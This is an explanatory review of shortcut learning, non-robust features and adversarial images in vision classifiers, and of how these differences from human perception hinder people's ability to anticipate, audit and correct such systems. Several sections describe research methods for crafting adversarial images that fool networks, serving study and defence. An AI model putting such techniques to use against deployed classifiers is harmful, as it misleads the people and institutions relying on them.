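# Non-human perceptual categories in AI vision and what they mean for predictability and oversight

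## What non-human perceptual categories are, and the argument about oversight

A perceptual category is a group of images that a person or a machine treats as the same kind of thing. People group a chihuahua with a wolfhound and keep both apart from a cat, mostly without knowing how they do it. Computer vision models also group images, and their groups match human ones well enough to be useful for sorting photographs, reading medical scans and steering cars. But models often reach the right label through properties of the image that people do not use, and they sometimes group images that people would keep apart. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have documented both differences, but there is dispute over how much they matter to the people who have to supervise such systems.

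### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "lion" or "container ship". Most classifiers are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers to calculate a score for each label from the pixel values. Engineers train the network on pictures that people have labelled, shifting the adjustable numbers slightly after each batch so that the correct labels score higher. They don't write down what a cow looks like. They keep some of the labelled pictures out of training as a test set. If the network also labels those correctly, it has learned something that applies to pictures it wasn't trained on.

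What exactly it has learned is harder to say. A cue is any property of an image that a person or a model uses to decide on a label, and training rewards the right label whichever cue produced it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case of this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. A test set with the same arrangement cannot separate the three, because each gives the right answer every time. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network's accuracy dropped to random guessing, so it had been going by position. People would have gone by shape,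 but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended answer. (The network was of a very simple type. A convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, could not have used this particular rule.)

### The cow on the beach

The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. Most pictures labeled "cow" contain grass, so a classifier that detects grass will get most of them right, but it can miss a cow on a beach.

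The best-known examples of this failure come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran cow photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These are anecdotes about one product, but *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives a similar example from a classifier trained for research, which labels a cow on grass correctly and does badly on a cow at home. Grass is a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. People also recognise objects faster in the expected setting, but as Geirhos and colleagues point out, their recognition suffers much less than the classifiers' when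 that setting is missing.

Moving the classifier from pastures to beaches is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train and test a model and the images it is later used on. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The change in background is a likely cause, though probably not the only one. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

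*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. On a benchmark meant to test how models handle animals in unusual settings, most of CLIP's errors were confusions between similar classes, so an error on one of these images does not prove that the setting caused it.

Larger and newer systems also have this problem. Vision-language models take images and text as input, answer in text, and learn from far more varied data than a classifier does. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 cases in which something in the picture points to a wrong answer, such as an open umbrella under a visibly sunny sky when the question is about the weather. Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on these multiple-choice questions, compared with about 41% for guessing, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.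 The scores were below chance largely because the researchers began with questions that GPT-4o, one of the fifteen, had got wrong. All fifteen models also date from 2025 or earlier. The result shows that shortcuts survive training on very large and diverse data, but it is a poor guide to how often they cause errors in use.

### Two ways to diverge

A model can differ from people by using a different cue for the same label or by drawing the boundary between two categories in a different place.

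*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares the cues that people and an image classifier called VGG-16 use to pick the odd one out of three pictures. From 4.7 million human choices and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, the researchers derived 68 properties that predict the human choices well and 70 that predict the network's. The human properties mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is food or an animal, while many of the network's concerned appearance, such as roundness or colour. The researchers then removed the properties one at a time to find out which ones drove each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, the person and the network made the same choice because of different properties. VGG-16 is an old network, but raters found the same tilt towards appearance in four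 others.

Accuracy scores cannot show this, so researchers also measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers fail on the same images than would be expected from their accuracies alone. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found no model whose error consistency with people is as high as people's with one another.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives a simple example of a different boundary, taken from Google DeepMind's research. When picking the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, grouping the fox with the starfish apparently because of background colour and texture.

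Harder cases come from adversarial images, which somebody has made or altered on purpose so that a model gives a label people would not give. In the classic form, an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Some of the cues that such changes exploit, called non-robust features, do predict the label on ordinary images. Other attackers create a meaningless pattern that the model labels with great confidence. Engineers can harden a classifier by training it on slightly altered images, and one might hope that a hardened classifier also categorizes things as people do.

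Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested that hope with four hardened classifiers. They took the classifiers two at a time and searched an image generator's output for pictures that one confidently labeled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 resulting pictures. The majority choice of the other nine predicted a participant's choice about 85% of the time. Each classifier predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

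Those pictures came from a search for disagreement, so the coin-flip figure doesn't measure how often the boundaries differ on ordinary photographs. But the search didn't force that figure, because it never consulted people. One of the four classifiers could have agreed with them nearly every time, and none did. Another 17 hardened classifiers that played no part in the search came closer to people. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

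*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Feather and colleagues took a natural image and constructed a second one that produced the same activity inside a network. When they matched the activity in the network's deeper layers, the second image looked like noise, and people could name the object in it barely better than by chance. Those layers therefore responded in the same way to two images that people see as different.

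The two divergences are connected. A model that uses grass as its cue for cows also has an odd category of cows, one that leaves out the cow on the beach and may include an empty field. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that captioned a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. The human and model categories include nearly the same everyday photographs, so the difference shows up only in unusual ones. Mahner and colleagues found something similar inside VGG-16, where the property that looked like "animal" had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. A difference in categories does not as reliably imply a difference in cues, because two observers can use the same cue and still divide it at different points, as two people do when they disagree about whether a shade is blue or green.

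### What oversight involves

Oversight, in the sense that matters here, is people's ability to anticipate, audit and correct what a system does.

Anticipating errors means knowing beforehand where the system will go wrong. For example, a farmer who uses cameras to count cattle along a coast needs to suspect, before relying on the count, that it may miss the animals on the sand.

Auditing a system means finding out why it gives the answers it gives. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned relatively little about pneumonia. Investigators found that it identified the hospital each scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

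Correcting a system means overriding a wrong answer or changing the system so that the error stops. Yang and colleagues tried changing the system, using an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on generated pictures that contained misleading objects, and its accuracy on misleading objects of other kinds rose from 35% to 78%. Its general performance dropped by 14%, which suggests that some of its ordinary score had come from the shortcuts.

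### The argument and the replies

The argument that perceptual divergence weakens oversight runs as follows.

1. Vision models decide partly by cues that people do not use, and they draw some boundaries between categories where people would not.
2. People predict what others will get right by assuming that others see as they do, and they carry the habit over to machines.
3. People therefore misjudge where a model will fail. They expect trouble in fog or at odd angles, where they would have trouble themselves, and none from a clear photograph of a cow on sand.
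4. When they inspect a failure, they look for something that would have misled a person, and they miss the cue that was at work.
5. They then repair the wrong thing. The cue stays in place and the failure comes back on other images.

The first two steps are empirical claims, and the rest of the argument depends on them. Step 4 also assumes that inspectors have no instrument that would show them the cue directly.

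Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the reasoning behind steps 2 and 3, mostly with language models in mind. People know from long experience where other people are likely to err, and institutions have built safeguards on that knowledge, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments. These safeguards assume that errors cluster around hard topics and tired workers. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors don't cluster this way, and that AI systems are no less confident when they are wrong. They concede that some of this strange behavior resembles human behavior, since survey respondents also change their answers when the wording changes.

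The best direct evidence for step 2 comes from mathematics problems, so it applies to vision only by analogy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 test questions on which ChatGPT 3.5 beat the average person (82% correct against 67%) and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the question. Participants who had to predict its answers still expected it to fail on the questions that people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lowered their opinion of the system more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary.

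Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, come closest to the argument's conclusion. They argue that "alien" failures resist integration into human institutions, and that the aim should be systems that fail "in ways we can understand, anticipate, and correct". But their examples are about reasoning and programming, and they class visual perception among the abilities that AI has already mastered. Readers who accept that classification may doubt that step 1 still matters much in practice. Defenders of the argument will reply that a model can achieve mastery, as benchmarks measure it, by using any cue that happens to work on the benchmark.

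Three replies recur in the debate:

- People can learn the habits of a strange system, much as they learn those of an animal, and in one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments the share of participants who divided tasks optimally between humans and the AI was 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box", against 55% when they gave it a name and a human manner.
- Tested reliability is enough, because if a system's measured error rate on the images it will meet is low, nobody needs to foresee or explain each failure.
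- Different errors help a team, since a person and a model that fail on different images can catch each other's mistakes and may do better together than either does alone.

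## Cues that predict a label but that people do not use

Training does not favor the cues that people use. It adjusts the network to lower the loss, a number that measures only how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. If a faint pattern in the pixels appears more often in pictures of cats than of dogs, giving that pattern some weight lowers the loss, whether or not people can see it. A network can therefore rely on different cues from people even when its training has gone as planned.

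### Texture against shape

One early demonstration used a cue that people can see perfectly well but mostly ignore. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted them into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went with the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. (Many of the pictures were hard for everyone, and these figures leave out the answers that matched neither.)

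The networks learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs where texture is enough to do fairly well. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most things, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full network.

The preference for texture came more from the training pictures than from the network's design. The researchers restyled the ImageNet photographs to look like randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. A network of the same design trained on these pictures learned to rely on shape and chose it 81% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%, though part of that drop probably comes from training on painting-like pictures and testing on photographs. Training on both kinds of picture, and then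 again on the ordinary ones, brought accuracy to 76.72%, slightly above the original. But the last round of training made texture useful again, so this result doesn't show that a network can stop using texture without losing accuracy. The four networks that sorted the mixed pictures date from 2015 or earlier, so we can't infer how current models behave from their percentages.

### Robust and non-robust features

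People can see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also rely on cues that people cannot make sense of, and they formally defined these cues.

Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. To make features comparable, the researchers scale each one so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

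$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the whole population of labelled images. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature points to the right label on balance. A feature is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change available. For some $\gamma > 0$,

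$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and $\inf$ picks out the one that does the most damage. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, and fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$.

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on dogs and −0.3 on cats, so its usefulness is 0.3. If the permitted changes to an image can shift the feature's value by 0.1, its usefulness is still 0.2 in the worst case, and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 0.5, its worst-case usefulness is −0.2, and the feature then points to the wrong label.

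In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight $w_f$, plus a constant $b$, and its answer is the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)\right]$$

When we multiply this out, each feature contributes its weight times $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, which is the quantity in the first definition, and the quantity in the second definition does not appear. Putting weight on a fragile feature therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as putting the same weight on an equally useful sturdy one.

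The definition concerns fragility and doesn't mention people. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people cannot understand fragile features, but experiments with human judges complicate that inference. The definition also leaves out some cues that people would reject. Grass is a shortcut for "cow", for example, but it is robust because no tiny change to the pixels removes a field of grass.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of non-robust features is so loose that it is empty. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that has the same value on every natural image, so every collection of images has non-robust features by this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework lets in some features of this kind, such as a good robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one. Their case therefore depends mostly on their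 experiment, which they say rules these features out because a network that learned from them would fail on ordinary pictures.

### The relabelling test

The main version used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and had five steps.

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture they chose a target label, and they searched for a tiny change to the pixels that made the classifier give that label. A picture of a dog might have "cat" as its target.
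3. They replaced the true label with the target. The dog still looked like a dog to any person, but its label was now "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these altered pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The experiment used two rules for choosing the target labels. Under the fixed rule, all pictures in a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". Under the random rule, each picture received a randomly chosen label. The new classifier labelled 43.7% of the clean test pictures correctly under the fixed rule and 63.3% under the random rule. Guessing gives 10%, and a classifier trained on the original pictures reached 95.3%.

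The fixed rule gives stronger evidence. Every visible cue in that training set is paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that had learned from the dogs' ears and tails would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. In the altered dogs, only the change to the pixels is associated with real cats. The classifier must have learned from that change, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs of cats.

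The random rule is weaker evidence, because the visible cues don't contradict the new labels. A change that pushes a dog towards "cat" may also make it slightly more cat-like in ways that survive small changes, and a classifier can learn this faint signal when nothing else predicts the label. Goh (2019) tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier on robust features only. It reached 23.5% accuracy under the random rule, so at least that much accuracy can come from leaked robust cues. Under the fixed rule it reached 6.81%, and Goh found no sign of a leak.

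Others have repeated the test with varying results. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 33.4% under the fixed rule and 62.0% under the random one. Nakkiran ran the fixed rule twice, with different limits on the pixel changes, and got 23.7% and 33.2%. In the first run the new classifier followed the misleading visible cues more often than the hidden ones, and in the second it followed the hidden ones more often. All of these scores are well above chance, so the hidden cues carry information about real photographs, but how much a network relies on them rather than on visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack.

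The result also explains why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile cues, a change that flips those cues will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

Some evidence suggests that some hidden cues might be in high-frequency information, roughly the finest detail in an image. Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered this information out of images and found that networks then performed worse, according to Communications of the ACM.

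### The same test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling test on five sets of medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes so that a common class does not dominate. A classifier trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue slides), against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), against 50% for guessing. They used the random rule, so Goh's caveat probably applies and some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust cues.

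They also tested how well a classifier performs without the fragile cues. They compared hardened classifiers, which rely mostly on robust features, with ordinary classifiers that could use any feature. They tested both on clean images and on images degraded by noise, blur, contrast changes and similar corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two sets on which they report the comparison in most detail.

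| Image set | Cues the classifier could use | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | All | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Mostly robust | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | All | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Mostly robust | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The ordinary classifiers were better on clean images in all five sets, and the hardened ones were better on corrupted images in four. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where even the classifier trained only on non-robust features did well on corrupted images. So a cue that is fragile against an attacker can still remain useful under blur and noise, though the two weaknesses went together in most of these sets.

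The study was limited to 32-by-32-pixel images, a single type of convolutional network, and artificial corruptions. The researchers did not test images from a different hospital, and they did not try training the ordinary classifiers on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Real features and quirks of one network

Some adversarial images do not rely on useful cues. Nakkiran searched for pixel changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Adversarial images made in the usual way fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he ran the relabelling test with his images, the new classifier got 2.5% of the clean pictures right. The images had exploited something peculiar to one network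 and contained nothing for another network to learn.

He also built a toy case in which such quirks arise even though the data contain no fragile cues in any ordinary sense. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and still works after very large changes to the pixels. But a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change about a ninetieth of that size.

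Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial images come from useful features, and that adversarial images will therefore remain after engineers have fixed the quirks.

Crawford and colleagues devised a way to measure how common each kind is. They train four more copies of a network from different random starting points, then compare the copies' answers to an image before and after an attack on the original network alters it. They divide the change in those answers by the change between two real pictures from the two classes concerned. A ratio near 1 means the attack altered a cue that all the copies learned, and a ratio near 0 means it exploited a blind spot of the original network, which they call an adversarial bug.

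On CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a ratio below 0.1 fell as the attacks grew stronger. It was 64.3% when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 steps, and 0.2% at 8 steps. So the weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones, though still small, almost always work through cues that the copies share. The cut-off of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary because there is no sharp line between the two kinds, and the method assumes that copies of a network learn much the same cues.

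The distinction between bugs and useful features matters when repairing a system, because bugs contribute nothing to accuracy. Crawford and colleagues found that a training method that steers networks away from unstable solutions removed many of the bugs but left the useful features as fragile as before. Earlier work they cite reports no loss of ordinary accuracy from this method.

### Artefacts

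A cue that predicts the label on new photographs may still not be a property of the thing photographed. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that the debate has wrongly treated non-robust features as either noise or real properties. He proposes that they could also be artefacts, which are patterns that the process of observing adds to what it observes. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine, which put a jagged shape in his vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the shape predicted the forest perfectly, though it was not part of the forest.

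He contrasts this with the possibility that networks detect real properties that people are not equipped to see. Some birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they can see real, strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us.

Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot use past observations to decide which to expect in future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the properties worth tracking, which gives us some reason to trust our own categories as a starting point. But it doesn't follow that categories that seem unnatural to us predict any worse, and a network that classifies well using them is some evidence that they need not.

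He suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real properties:

- Researchers can sort non-robust features into kinds and find out which choices in a network's design produce each kind. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) made a start on this by separating collections of weak cues that become useful in combination from good cues mixed with useless ones. Buckner sees little reason to keep the mixtures, since a better cue could always replace them.
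- They can check whether very different methods find the same feature. The relabelling test offers some support here, since five network designs learned from the same altered pictures. But all of them worked with the same collection of photographs, so a trace left by the cameras or the file format would pass this check too.
- They can intervene on the feature and see whether the world changes. Taking migraine medication does nothing to the forest. An adversarial attack is not an intervention in this sense, because it changes the picture and leaves the dog as it was.

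Buckner concedes that the line between artefacts and real properties depends partly on purpose, since a film director may want lens flares. For a medical classifier, the purpose and the practical difference are both fairly clear. A pattern that one scanner leaves in its images will stop predicting disease when the hospital buys another scanner, while a real but invisible property of the tissue should carry over. Mouton and colleagues' results don't show which kind of pattern is involved, because blur and noise would remove a faint real property as easily as an artefact.

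### What removing the cues costs

These experiments support the claim that models classify images partly by cues that people do not use. They also show that these cues, though fragile, make a classifier more accurate on images like those in the training set. An engineer who trains a classifier to ignore them, so that it is easier to supervise, gives up some of that accuracy.

Non-robust features make a model harder to audit. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on them, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, an explanation that mentions only an animal's ears and tail leaves out part of what produced the label.

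The figures from Mouton and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when hardening a classifier is worthwhile. On PathMNIST, the hardened classifier loses about 12.5 percentage points on clean images and gains about 20.9 on corrupted ones. If all errors are equally serious, it is the better choice once more than about 37% of images are as degraded as the corrupted ones in the test. On OctMNIST the threshold is about 24%. A clinic whose images nearly all resemble the training set would therefore get more correct answers from the classifier that uses the fragile cues, but it would have to know that its images fit this description and notice if that changed. Accuracy on clean images is not enough to predict accuracy on degraded ones, since the same classifier drops from 88.55% to 24.89%.

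## Whether people can see what adversarial images show the machine

Ilyas and colleagues inferred that people cannot make sense of the fragile cues networks use. If so, an inspector has little chance of finding the cause of a failure by eye. But their evidence came from networks, not from human judges. Other researchers have shown adversarial images to several thousand people, often asking them to guess the label a network gave. People beat chance in most of these experiments. Researchers disagree about how far above chance people score and whether this skill would help anyone supervise a real system.

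### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. The first of their eight experiments used 48 patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, an influential early network. The patterns don't depict anything in the ordinary sense, but AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects such as "pinwheel" or "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from its labels for the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance. People tended to prefer the random label for only three of the 48 patterns.

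This could be a shallow skill, since people could choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a round golden blob by colour alone. To test this, the second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, so the options for that image were "bagel" and "pretzel". Most participants still favoured AlexNet's first choice. The next two experiments offered all 48 labels at once. In one of them, the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

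The last four experiments moved on to other kinds of adversarial image:

- coloured static that a network labelled as, for example, a robin
- handwritten digits with some pixels altered so that a network read a different digit
- photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, enough to turn a daisy into a "jaguar"
- computer-rendered objects with a surface texture that fooled a network from several angles, such as an orange that it labelled a power drill

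In every experiment, at least 81% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions are a reliable guide to a network's answers, even for images made to fool it.

### Two ways of counting the same answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the network. The table compares the two measures.

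| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns made to fool AlexNet | AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns | AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
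| Coloured static | Eight images, match one to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 patterns will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted every participant with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one, so a person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48. The average participant matched the network on about five patterns, and none of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched it on as many as half of the 48.

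Dujmović and colleagues also calculated how blindfolded participants would score on this count. With a 1/48 chance of matching each pattern, about 36% would have no matches, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives a baseline of roughly 45%, not zero, for the 88% in the table.

Both measures are valid. The share of people above chance shows whether human and machine answers are related at all, which they clearly are, and mean agreement shows how strong the relation is. If everybody agreed with a network on 55% of two-choice trials, nearly everybody would score above chance given enough trials, but they would still be wrong about the network's answer 45% of the time. That error rate matters to a supervisor who has to predict a system's answers.

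Agreement with the network also varied widely between patterns. One of AlexNet's "chainlink fence" patterns looks like a chain-link fence, and it was the only pattern for which most people chose the network's label from 48 options. For at least three-quarters of the patterns, the most popular human answer differed from the network's label. Zhou and Firestone reported the more favourable figure that the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% for guessing. Both figures are consistent with the idea that people can rule out many labels but usually can't settle on one.

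### Labels that fit equally well

If people are eliminating labels by colour and outline, they should do badly when every label fits the pattern's colour and outline. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the AlexNet patterns. The network labelled one of them, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". For this pattern, one group of 100 people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange curve. Another group chose between the network's label and three random ones. Across the ten patterns, the group with random labels agreed with the network 49.8% of the time and the group with competing labels 28.5%, while guessing would give 25%.

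The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the choice hard, and did so for only ten patterns, so 28.5% is not an estimate of how people would do in general. But the network also had "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" among its 1,000 labels and still gave "volcano" a confidence above 99%. People either did not see the features that separated a volcano from a lighter for the network, or did not connect them with volcanoes.

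People's success with one pattern also did little to predict their success with another. The algorithm had made five patterns for each class. Agreement was well above chance when Dujmović and colleagues used the pattern that people had rated most like the class and below chance when they used the one rated least like it, though the network was equally confident about both.

The researchers made their own adversarial static by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until a network gave a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images and had to pick the one that matched the label. They scored at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone used static made by a different method. They remark that on very close inspection it often contains a small "object" near the centre, which may be why people could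 match some of it.

Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture holds that people will tend to judge that an adversarial image resembles the class networks assign to it if the noise is visible, the image fools different networks and still does so after changes such as rotation, and those networks recognise ordinary objects as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically. When the alternatives were random, people did better than chance, as the conjecture predicts. When the alternatives were competing ones, people did slightly worse than chance, and a randomly chosen person and network agreed only about 10% of the time, although two networks agreed more than 90% of the time. The test was biased against the conjecture, because Dujmović had removed patterns that plainly depicted their class.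 Even so, people need not share a cue that ten networks have in common.

The two groups also disagree about why people can't see what networks report in some images. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after every pixel was changed slightly. They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight, so they regard such images as poor evidence about how people and networks categorise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks use changes that people see clearly and ignore, such as a new colour or an odd pose. The disagreement matters a great deal for theories of vision but less for oversight, because an inspector will miss a cue that is too fine to see and may well dismiss one that seems irrelevant.

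### Small changes to ordinary photographs

The fooling patterns look strange, but an altered photograph still looks like a photograph of the original object, so the question is whether the alteration affects people at all.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures so that an ensemble of ten networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. They first blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, to bring the networks closer to human sight. Each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to notice on a screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of two labels.

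Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers compared the altered pictures with copies that had the same alteration added upside down. Participants made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often with the real alteration (the 95% confidence interval in a later report of the same data). In another condition, participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half of the time for all three pairs of classes, so the alterations pushed their choices in a particular direction.

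The effect depended largely on time pressure, since people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit and found error rates of 13.5% with the real alteration and 8.9% with the upside-down one. They acknowledge that some of the original effect may have come from alterations that covered important parts of the picture.

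In their main experiments, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and the alterations were only 2 to 16 steps in size. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Asking both questions helps separate the effect of the alterations from a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy, because that preference would not change with the question.

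The alterations influenced people's answers. Across the four sizes of alteration, the roughly 390 participants sided with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With alterations of only 2 steps, they did so on 52% of trials. On the same kind of choice, a network that had played no part in making the alterations followed them 85.3% of the time. Inattention pulls the human figure towards 50%, but the researchers had screened participants with easy trial questions, so it can explain only a little of the gap between people and the network.

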